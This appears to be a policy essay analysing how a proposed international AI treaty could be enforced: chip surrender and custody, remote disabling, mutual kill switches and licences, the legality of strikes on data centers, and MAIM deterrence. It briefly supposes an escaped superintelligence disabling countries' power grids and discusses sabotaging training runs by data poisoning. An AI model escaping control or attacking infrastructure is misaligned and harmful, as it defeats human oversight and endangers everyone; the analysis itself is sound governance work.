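Article XI lets the Executive Council "require relinquishment of AI hardware" once it has confirmed a violation, but does not specify a recipient. A state could sell the chips to a company in a friendly country and claim to have complied, since both drafts presume approval for chip sales between members. Article II also defines AI hardware to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips. An order would therefore have to list the items and name the recipient.

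Under Article V, nobody may destroy AI chips without oversight. The owner must use an approved method, inspectors record the result in a destruction certificate, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. The drafters wrote this rule for worn-out and surplus chips. It also matters for enforcement, because Article XII requires a state to end a Protective Action once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. A government under attack could therefore stop the attack by destroying its own chips, but only if inspectors were willing to come and verify the destruction.

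Forcible seizure is most practical while chips are in transit. In October 2003 the owner of the *BBC China*, a German ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the parts. Taking chips from a data center inside a hostile country would be much harder, even if the law allowed it. Installed in today's servers, 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or 100 large truckloads, and troops would have to hold the site during loading. A state prepared to go that far would probably destroy the chips instead.

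### Why declared sites make chips easier to take

When states bring their covered chip clusters into declared facilities, large data centers can stay where they are. Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move into bigger buildings and their owners to use them remotely. The monitoring body can also ask a state to consolidate its chips into fewer sites.

MIRI wants chips consolidated mainly so that inspectors can see them, but also so that they are easier to disable. The September 2025 notes on If Anyone Builds It say that consolidation makes chips easier to strike in a crisis, and give the example of Natanz and Fordow, the two sites where Iran agreed to keep its centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal. Israel and the United States bombed both sites in June 2025. In the November notes, MIRI dropped the Iranian example from this article and wrote of disabling chips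 rather than destroying them.

Iran is weaker evidence than the September notes suggest, because foreign governments had known about both sites for years before the deal. A government deciding whether to consolidate its chips might still remember that Iran accepted limits on where it could enrich uranium and later lost the sites. It would have good reason to keep its chips in many small buildings, or to put its declared sites next to hospitals. The drafts forbid states from splitting up clusters to evade the rules. They also require declared sites to be accessible to inspectors, for example within 12 hours of an airport with international flights, but they don't require the sites to be away from cities. MIRI left out such a rule partly because it thinks data centers can probably be shut down without much harm to people nearby.

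Smaller countries are most at risk from a surrender order because the coalition agreement lets the United States and China each block an order against itself, but gives a country such as Brazil no such power. Consolidating chips would still put the two powers at risk, since another state could use force under Article XII without a council vote. They might be more willing to consolidate in steps, with each moving a tenth of its chips before either moved the next tenth.

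Article V gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but the drafters' own plan, in an appendix by Scher and colleagues, allows two years for the smallest. The plan covers clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. A state that followed it would be in breach of Article V from day 121, and the council could order it to surrender chips. Writing the staged timetable into Article V would remove the conflict, though the drafters worry that it would also give states more opportunities to hide chips.

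### Libya, Syria and Iran

Governments have removed dangerous equipment and materials from other countries before, and the quantities were similar to those an AI treaty might involve.

| Country | What left | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Nuclear and missile equipment, including centrifuge parts | 25 tonnes by air, then about 1,000 tons by sea | January and March 2004 |
| Syria | Chemical weapons and their ingredients | Most of a declared 1,300 tonnes | January to June 2014 |
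| Iran | Low-enriched uranium | More than 11 tonnes | December 2015 |

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and the first American cargo plane left with equipment less than six weeks later. Muammar Gaddafi's government cooperated because it wanted sanctions lifted. In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of a NATO bombing campaign, and North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. A government that hands over its chips will want assurance that this won't make it easier to overthrow. Article XII forbids states to use Protective Actions for regime change, but the government might not trust that promise.

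Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in September 2013, after the United States had threatened to bomb it. Inspectors watched it disable its production equipment by the end of October. Removing the chemicals took longer because of the civil war and Syrian delays. The first load left on 7 January 2014 and the last on 23 June, more than four months after the target date. The Security Council had to authorise the removal because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to acquire or transfer such weapons. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 suggests that Syria had not declared everything. A chip register would also be vulnerable to incomplete declarations, although sales records would make them easier to detect.

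Iran shipped its uranium to Russia on 28 December 2015 and received natural uranium in exchange. It also put about 13,000 surplus centrifuges into IAEA-monitored storage at Natanz. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and by July 2019 Iran had again exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on its stock of enriched uranium. Removal had gained a few years. A similar delay might be enough for an AI treaty if its members used the time well.

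All three governments cooperated, at least partly, in return for something they wanted. Under the MIRI drafts, the council would order a state to surrender chips after a disputed finding, when the state may see nothing to gain from obeying.

AI chips would also be harder to seize than these materials in some ways. Nerve agents have no customers and the centrifuges belonged to governments, but private companies own most AI chips and earn money from them. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, 100,000 H100s bring in $4.8 million a day, and the businesses that rent them may depend on them. Moving the servers would be much safer than moving sarin ingredients through a war zone, but it would be much harder to decide whose servers to take. A violator can also replace its chips faster than Libya could replace centrifuge parts that came from a secret network.

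### How many chips a violation costs

Neither draft sets how many chips a state must give up for a given violation, so the council could order it to give up ten or all of them. The right number depends on whether the aim is to punish the violation or to prevent another one.

Making a violator surrender some of its chips can punish it but does very little to slow it down. Suppose the council found China in violation and ordered it to surrender a tenth of the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's site in Horinger. Those 8,100 chips would be worth around $250 million at MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The site would then need 32 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 29 before. To make the same run take a year, China would have to give up 92% of the site's chips.

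The violator could also buy replacements, because neither draft suspends the presumption of approval for sales to a state that has just surrendered chips. To prevent this, the council would have to combine the order with a ban on new deliveries for a fixed period. The coalition agreement, unlike the book treaty, lets the council limit the world's annual production of AI chips, but this would restrict every buyer.

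The council could leave the chips in place and take only the fast networking equipment that training needs. This would harm innocent users less than removing the servers. It would work only while inspectors stayed on site to check that nobody had installed new cables, and only until someone found a way to train well over slow connections. The drafts ban research into such methods for that reason.

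An annex could set a starting penalty for each kind of violation. A state that hid chips might lose all of the hidden ones. A state that carried out an illegal training run might lose the chips it used and an equal number of others. The annex should count chips in H100-equivalents, because otherwise a state could hand over its oldest ones.

### Custody and return

The drafts don't specify who would hold or guard surrendered chips, or whether the owner would get them back. They are clearer about states that leave the treaty, whose chips must be either moved to a place the agency or council approves or made permanently inoperable. Negotiators could copy that wording into Article XI, but they would still have to choose the place.

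The quickest option is to leave the chips where they are, switched off and under seal. If Anyone Builds It quotes the IAEA as saying that it has more than 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. Seals would suit a dispute that might end within weeks. But they only reveal tampering, so a government that broke them could have its chips running again the same day.

Moving the chips abroad would prevent that. The agency would have no territory, but it could rent a guarded building from a member. The IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019 on similar terms. The United States and China would be poor hosts, because each would be holding its main rival's hardware. Any host that could use the chips would have a conflict of interest, because it would gain from voting to find a violation. The treaty should either forbid the host to use the chips or require that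 any income from renting them out go to their owner.

MIRI's notes also raise the possibility of putting important AI infrastructure in third countries from the start. The host could confiscate or destroy it if the owner's government left the treaty. It could do the same after a violation, without an army having to enter the violator's territory. A host would need enough electricity for huge data centers and enough independence to act against a great power, and few countries have both. Neither the United States nor China is likely to place its most valuable computers in a country that its rival could pressure or invade.

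Time in custody also matters more for chips than for uranium. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the life of an AI chip at only a few years, so an owner who got its chips back after three years would have lost most of their value. When it made the order, the council could set a return date, perhaps six months away, and extend it only if the state still wasn't complying. If the council wanted to keep the chips longer, selling them to an approved buyer and paying the owner would be fairer.

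The servers' drives may hold customers' data or saved copies of the illegal model. Inspectors would need to remove and seal the copies and let customers recover their data before anything left the building.

Surrendering chips is especially difficult when they come from military computers. Article V applies to state-owned clusters as well as private ones, and neither draft exempts state-owned clusters from surrender. But no defence ministry would willingly send servers that had held its secrets to a foreign country. Supervised destruction would be easier to accept, because officials could erase the drives first and watch the inspectors throughout. It would also penalise the ministry itself if the ministry had carried out the illegal run, whereas the present wording would let a government keep its military chips and surrender a private company's.

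### Owners and customers

Consolidating chips at monitored sites doesn't change who owns them. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, governments could buy chips outright or offer owners benefits, such as cheap electricity, for moving them there. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction. For the United States, the plan cites the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation.

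All of these payments are for owners who cooperate with consolidation. The drafts provide nothing for a company that loses its chips because someone else in the same country broke the treaty. American law may not protect it either. In 1941 the US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the owners nothing for the terminals. A court might treat chips the same way if the government destroyed them in an emergency. The owner would have a stronger claim if the government handed working chips to an international agency, because that would look much more like an ordinary taking.

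The violating state should compensate innocent chip owners, but a company that carried out the illegal run should get nothing. The government that failed to prevent the violation would then bear the cost, so it would have to choose carefully whose chips to give up. This would work badly if the government couldn't pay. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes each state pay to destroy its own weapons, but Syria said it couldn't afford to, and other governments paid most of the cost.

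Foreign ownership further complicates seizure. If a Malaysian university broke the training cap and Malaysia had to surrender 5,000 chips, the easiest to collect might belong to an American cloud company. Many investment treaties require compensation when a government takes a foreign investor's property, so Malaysia could obey the AI treaty and then lose an arbitration case for doing so. A clause giving the AI treaty priority would protect Malaysia, but it would leave the American company without a remedy unless it also provided compensation.

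The company's customers may lose more than the company. A hospital that rents computing to read scans owns no chips, so it would have no claim under a rule that compensated only owners. Cloud contracts also commonly excuse the provider when a government order interrupts its service. Article XII requires states to minimise harm to essential services when they take Protective Actions, but Article XI has no such rule for surrender orders. A surrender order that cut off the hospital could therefore face fewer legal constraints than a military strike that did the same.

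Advance notice would prevent much of this harm. The operator could have 30 days to move customers elsewhere, while inspectors slowed the connections between chips and checked that the chips were running only existing models. If the council thought even this delay too dangerous, it could exempt a small number of chips for hospitals and other essential services. Neither measure would work if the government had expelled the inspectors.

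### The state of remote disabling

Disabling chips remotely would avoid the need to send trucks and troops to seize them. Article VII of the coalition agreement lists remote disabling among the methods the technical body may choose to monitor declared sites. It would "allow the Executive Council to disable chips if compliance cannot be verified", so the council would not need to find a violation first. But if the decision needs consensus, the United States and China could each block the disabling of their own chips. The book treaty doesn't mention switching chips off remotely. It allows monitoring devices on chips and, like the coalition agreement, requires operators to power off chips that inspectors can't verify.

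The technology to track and monitor AI chips securely isn't ready. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could require new firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, to report its location. They accept that owners could choose not to install the update and that a determined government could probably get around the security on today's chips, so they would use firmware mainly against private smugglers. Better protection would have to be built into the hardware. The study MIRI relies on estimates that new chips with secure monitoring might take four years to produce. MIRI thinks adding such monitoring to existing chips could take one or two years, if somebody was already tracking them.

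Location checks are the most advanced part. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Beijing. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. It also reveals nothing about what the chip is computing.

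In the United States, the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they did not put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill's easier options are inspections and company statements, so a seller might comply without changing its chips.

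On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The main one would ban the sale to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell models for at least 18 months, but it would not disable chips that China already has.

Hardware that needs a licence to run is less mature than location checks. In 2023 Intel began selling server processors with extra features that stay locked until the customer pays for them, which shows that the basic idea works against ordinary customers. A government with a well-equipped laboratory would be much harder to stop. In September 2025 the researcher James Petrie published a design that would put thousands of small security circuits throughout an AI chip. Each would check the licence separately, so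 an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Nobody has yet shown that a mass-produced AI chip can withstand an attack by such a government.

Chipmakers object to kill switches. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips have none and should have none, because a deliberate weakness would help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in it within about a year, and the project failed. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. A few days before Reber wrote, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected back doors in chips it sold in China, and few Chinese buyers would want a chip that the US government could switch off.

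The security argument against a universal off switch for chips is still a good one, because anyone who stole its keys could shut down hospitals and banks around the world, and a mistake could do the same. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Most of them could be repaired, unlike chips permanently destroyed by a switch.

### Mutual kill switches and shared licences

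MIRI's notes discuss two stronger barriers to leaving the treaty, but neither draft adopts them. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's data centers, so either country could permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, every new chip could need regular approval from several countries to keep running.

Either mechanism would overcome the coalition agreement's biggest weakness, which is that China can block a finding against itself. With mutual kill switches, the United States could shut down the Chinese chips without a vote, and with shared licences it could refuse renewal.

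It could also do this when China had broken no rule. During a crisis over Taiwan, each government might act first because it feared that the other was about to shut down its computers. The danger would be greater if one side had secretly removed the switches from its own chips, because it could disable its rival's chips and keep training. Permanent shutdown would also be expensive. OpenAI's site in Abilene has about a million H100-equivalents, which would cost more than $30 billion at MIRI's 2025 price. A switch that only paused the chips would be safer and would still stop a training run.

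Licences also take effect with a delay, because a chip keeps running until its current licence expires. With one-day licences, the 81,000 chips at Horinger could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations after the United States refused to renew them, more than three times the training cap. To keep the total below the cap, licences would have to expire within seven hours at Horinger and within about half an hour at Abilene. But with licences that short, a broken internet connection could shut down a compliant data center. Longer licences might be acceptable if their main purpose was to prevent much larger runs.

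A different way of sharing the keys would reduce the risk of abuse. The United States, China and the technical body could each hold one, and a chip would run if any two of them approved. The United States alone couldn't shut down Chinese chips, because China and the technical body could keep them running. China couldn't run its own chips without approval from one of the others. The technical body would in effect decide every dispute, so neither country could be allowed to veto its decisions on licences.

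This would apply only to new chips. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made after such a system began would provide about 70% of the total after one year. Scher and colleagues warn against taking comfort from such a percentage, because the danger depends on how many uncontrolled chips remain. A few thousand older chips would be enough to break the training cap within a week, so inspectors would have to keep monitoring all the older chips until their owners retired them.

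## Military and cyber action against violators

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called in Time magazine for a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Article XII of both MIRI drafts turns this idea into a treaty right, allowing any single member state to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI. The state doesn't have to warn the Executive Council first or wait for it to find a violation.

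### What Article XII allows

The article begins by declaring ASI development anywhere a threat to every party, citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and concluding that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions".

Paragraph 2 lets a member act only on evidence that a state or other actor is carrying out activities aimed at ASI, or "imminently intends" to, in violation of Article I or Articles IV to VIII. A member could therefore strike before a training run began, for example if a government had moved 20,000 chips to a secret site and hired engineers. The member would still need evidence of what the chips were for, because the presumption of intent arguably applies only once a run has broken a limit.

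The action must be "necessary and proportionate to prevent activities". The wording and the ordinary law of self-defence both favour reading this as proportionate to what it takes to stop the project, so that a state may destroy one data center but not a whole power grid. If it instead means proportionate to the harm that ASI could do, almost anything would qualify, since the drafters expect ASI to kill everyone. Except in emergencies, force is a last resort after milder steps such as sanctions.

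Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty permits means "such as" cyber sabotage, seizing chips, destroying AI hardware by military action and disabling particular facilities, so the list is open-ended. It doesn't mention killing researchers or exclude the use of nuclear weapons. There is a precedent for killing scientists, since Israel killed at least ten Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Negotiators could easily prohibit both killing researchers and using nuclear weapons.

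States that act against a violator may not annex territory, occupy it permanently, extract resources or pursue wider military aims. But an army could hold a data center for months while it removed the servers.

Each action also requires a public statement that explains its purpose, identifies the targets and promises to stop once the target meets stated conditions. A government that wanted to comply would then know how. The requirement suits airstrikes better than covert sabotage. The United States and Israel, for example, have never officially admitted to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. A state could also delay its statement indefinitely by claiming that security did not yet permit one.

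An action must end when inspectors certify that the project has stopped, when they verify that the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. In the coalition agreement, "the coalition" issues the certificate. If the council or its technical body has to issue it, the United States and China could each block a certificate that would end its own attack.

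Members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. The promise covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and a government whose data center had just been blown up would almost certainly decide that the attack did not meet them.

### When the attacker is on the council

The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the responses in Article XI.

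Suppose the United States bombs a data center in Vietnam because sales records and an informant suggest an illegal training run, but the chips were actually being used for weather forecasting. Under the book treaty, eight votes would be enough to find that the United States had misused Article XII, and the council could then reprimand it or call for sanctions. Under the coalition agreement, the United States could block that finding by withholding its consent. Vietnam would have no vote in either case unless it held an elected seat on the larger council.

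Neither draft specifies whether the council should judge necessity by what the attacker knew at the time or by what inspectors found later. If the attacker's honest mistake is a complete defence, Vietnam bears the whole loss. Neither draft requires the attacker to pay compensation or sets a deadline for the review. A fairer rule would excuse an honest mistake but still make the attacker pay for the damage.

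Letting every member act alone also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose 20 states are able to attack a foreign data center, and each has a 2% chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that it must. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them attacks is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Real governments share intelligence and fear retaliation, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the decision would still rest with the most alarmed government.

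The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring an attacker to first persuade, say, three members from different regions, and letting it act alone only if the run would otherwise finish before they could answer. If each of the 20 states had a 2% chance of making the mistake in a given year, and an attack required three others to have independently made the same mistake, the annual risk would fall from 33% to about 0.06%. In practice an attacker would press its allies to agree, so the drop would be much smaller.

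*If Anyone Builds It* concedes that no treaty can stop a determined government from acting alone. Even so, this treaty doesn't have to declare such action lawful in advance.

### Is training a model an armed attack?

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. The international lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, list three exceptions, which are the consent of the affected state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. The Security Council's vetoes make its authorisation unlikely when it matters most, so Article XII relies on self-defence. Its argument has four steps:

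1. States may defend themselves against an armed attack.
2. They may do so before the attack begins, if it is imminent.
3. Developing ASI is an armed attack on everyone, or makes one imminent.
4. Force is necessary to stop it, and proportionate.

Using force in self-defence before an attack is controversial because Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments that think the right extends to imminent attacks usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

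A training run that will finish tonight fits the part of Webster's test about having little time for deliberation, but the test also requires that an attack be coming. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that whether an operation counts as an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects", and the International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) applies that standard to AI. A training run has no violent effects outside its data center. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

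MIRI could reply that waiting for the effects of ASI would mean waiting until nobody could respond. Some governments have moved toward this view. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that imminence depends partly on how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. If an escaped ASI would kill everyone, the last chance to stop it might be during training. But Wright was mainly discussing terrorists who already wanted to attack, whereas a company training a chatbot has no plan to attack anyone.

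The lack of hostile intent may not matter, because the scale-and-effects test depends on what happens, not on motives. Identifying the attacker is harder, because an ASI that had escaped control would not be acting for the state that built it, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice read Article 51 as covering attacks by states. The United States and several other governments reject that reading.

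Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state seeking sole control of ASI is seeking total dominance over its rivals, which can be considered an act of war, so a rival that sabotages the project is defending itself. This may well persuade a frightened government, but it is legally weak. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the only limits on a state's armaments are those it has accepted. An AI treaty would supply such a limit, but breaking an arms-control treaty is not an armed attack.

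After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. In 2004, an expert panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted self-defence against imminent attacks but said that states should take more distant threats to the Security Council. It reasoned that if one state could strike first at a distant threat, all states could.

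The best legal argument for allowing airstrikes on violators comes from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They might also hesitate, then, to condemn a limited airstrike meant to save everybody. But the court left the question open only for a state defending itself against an attack.

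A self-defence claim would therefore probably fail for a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP but be much stronger if a model had already escaped and begun disabling other countries' power grids. The treaty's presumption that both projects aim at ASI would not help in court, because the legal question is whether there is an attack.

### Can a state agree in advance to an attack?

Consent may be a better legal basis than self-defence. A state that joins the treaty accepts Article XII, and so arguably agrees that other members may attack its data centers if it breaks the rules. (This can't justify attacks on states that never joined.)

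States have made similar agreements before. Under the African Union's founding treaty, the union may intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only after its assembly has decided to. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is closer to Article XII. It let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone if they could not agree on a joint response, with the "sole aim" of restoring the island's constitutional order. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. The treaty limited the purpose of intervention at least as clearly as Article XII does, yet Turkish troops have occupied about a third of the island ever since.

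Lawyers still disagree about whether the Cyprus treaty could authorise force. A government can also change its mind. If China announced that it no longer consented to attacks on its territory, the United States would find it much harder to argue that China had agreed to a strike. The United States could answer that China had to give 12 months' notice to leave the treaty and couldn't cancel one article immediately.

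A larger problem is that many lawyers regard the ban on aggressive force as a peremptory norm, a rule that states can't set aside by agreement. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's obligations under the Charter also prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. If consent makes the attack lawful under the Charter, there is no conflict and Article 103 has no effect. If it doesn't, Article XII can't make the attack lawful.

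The promise not to retaliate is just as uncertain. If a strike was unlawful and large enough to be an armed attack, the target would have a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, whatever the AI treaty said about reprisals.

The drafters could avoid most of these problems by asking the Security Council to authorise Protective Actions when the treaty took effect. All five permanent members would have to accept the resolution, but only once, when they had just agreed to halt AI development. Any one of them could later veto an attempt to repeal it. The resolution could require a finding by the book treaty's council before any use of force, since the Security Council is unlikely to let each treaty member decide for itself. It would also cover states outside the treaty.

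### Sabotage and strikes on data centers

Cyber operations are much easier to justify than bombing. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning (secretly corrupting the data a model learns from) is unlikely to count as force. It could still be an unlawful intervention if it coerced a state over something the state is entitled to decide for itself. They think whether it does depends on the case, and that carefully limited sabotage might break no rule.

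A treaty would strengthen the case for sabotage, because a state that has promised not to train large models can no longer claim that training them is its own business. Other members could also defend an operation below the level of force as a countermeasure against the breach. Negotiators could therefore let any member use reversible cyber operations, such as corrupting a training run, and require a vote before anyone damaged hardware or risked lives.

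A state with the right to use force may still have no lawful target to bomb. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that under the laws of war, a data center is a civilian object unless its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action. Destroying it must also bring a definite military advantage. A military data center usually meets both conditions, but a commercial one training a chatbot in violation of the treaty may not.

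Article XII's rule on protecting civilians is also weaker than existing law. States must minimise harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war require all feasible precautions and forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, however important the mission. The treaty couldn't lower that standard, but a commander might think it had. Replacing the phrase with a reference to the laws of war would fix this.

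In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. ICT4Peace wrote afterward that large data centers often serve banks, hospitals and armed forces from the same building. A strike on the servers used for an illegal training run could also cut off a hospital in another country.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The threat of attack might deter violations even if courts would condemn the attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes such a deterrence system, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that might bring total dominance, starting with covert methods and escalating to cyberattacks and strikes on data centers.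 If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to race. They present MAIM as a description of how states will behave, not as a call for attacks.

Article XII depends on the same threat as MAIM, which needs no treaty. In April 2025, MIRI assessed MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence and found it weak on most of them. The table summarises that assessment and applies the same conditions to MIRI's own later drafts.

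| Condition | MAIM | MIRI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build ASI without crossing the red line | Doubtful, since the line may come too late | Yes, if the training cap is low enough |
| Others can see when someone crosses it | Hard, because it depends on spying | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| The line is clear | No | Clear for training runs, vague for research |
| The threatened attack would work | It would probably cause only a delay | Easier at declared sites, still doubtful at hidden ones |
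| The attacker would really carry it out | Uncertain | Uncertain between nuclear powers |
| The cost outweighs the gain from ASI | Doubtful | Better, since a violator also loses the benefits of the treaty |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Much of the argument about MAIM concerns the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They cite projections that getting from there to ASI would take months or years, which would leave time to respond. MIRI replies that the transition might be much faster, and that AI companies are automating their research so gradually that rivals could never identify the day the line was crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. They note that American generals have never specified which cyberattack would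 provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

That comparison is only partly convincing. A blackout is obvious, whereas a rival may not know that AI systems have taken over a company's research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's designers admit. MIRI adds that MAIM is circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but needs inspections to know when to make the threat. A treaty avoids this problem because its members agree to inspections at the start. The training cap also draws the line much earlier than automated research, as MIRI had recommended.

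### Would the threat be credible?

To deter a violator, an attack must be able to stop the project. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer can also resume a sabotaged training run from an earlier saved copy of the model. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and MIRI reports that this slowed development but never stopped it.

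Good security makes sabotage harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a regime based on sabotage needs projects secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but not rival governments. AI companies can't easily aim for that level, and the same defences often work against both. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack, the regime would depend on the threat of missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "dangerously unstable".

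Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND made a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. The objection is that a state loses its project whether it stops because of a threat or carries on and gets attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that continuing is worse for a state than stopping, because a state that continues has to spend heavily on protecting its project and faces steadily worse attacks. A treaty gives a state a stronger reason to stop, because a member that complies can keep using existing AI and buying chips, and it knows that its rivals have stopped too. A violator risks losing all of that as well as its data center.

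Governments must also believe that the attacker would go through with it, and this is the biggest weakness of Article XII. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear sites. In 1963 American officials sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear program, but the Soviets weren't interested, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Training an AI model looks harmless until something goes wrong, so a government might well hesitate to risk nuclear war over it. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that states worried that a rival's AI might neutralise their nuclear weapons could be quick to use force in a crisis, even if the worry was unjustified.

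### How sure should an attacker be?

A rough calculation shows when force might be worth the risk. Let q be the chance that a training run would lead to human extinction, s the chance that a strike would prevent this, and w the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. If such a war would kill a billion of the eight billion people now alive, the strike saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

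q × s × 8 > w × 1.

With s at 50% and w at 2%, q has to exceed 0.5%. An ordinary model trained with three times the permitted compute surely poses far less risk than that, since many similar models are already in use, but a secret run at ten thousand times the cap might not. The threshold would be lower for someone who also counted the people who would otherwise live in the future, and higher for someone who thought the strike likely to fail.

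The numbers are only illustrations, but they show a problem with the presumption of intent, which treats both runs as attempts to build ASI. Attacking a nuclear power over the smaller run would be reckless. The treaty could set a much higher threshold for military action than for sanctions and other penalties, for example 10²⁶ FLOP. But a violator could then exceed the cap by a factor of 50 without risking attack. MIRI would reasonably object to this, because better algorithms make a run of any given size more dangerous each year. The threshold for force would therefore have to fall over time too.

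Two RAND papers favor relying less on the threat of attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and more resilient societies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that neither side would gain much by attacking first. Resilience would make panic less likely, but data centers that can survive an attack can also survive a Protective Action. Resilience looks safer than a standing permission to bomb unless MIRI is right that one ASI could kill everyone, in which case a government could not survive its rival's success.

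### Iran in 2025 and 2026

MIRI cites the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent for Protective Actions. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in almost twenty years, mainly because Iran had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The 35-member board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. It did not conclude that Iran was building a bomb, and a few days later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

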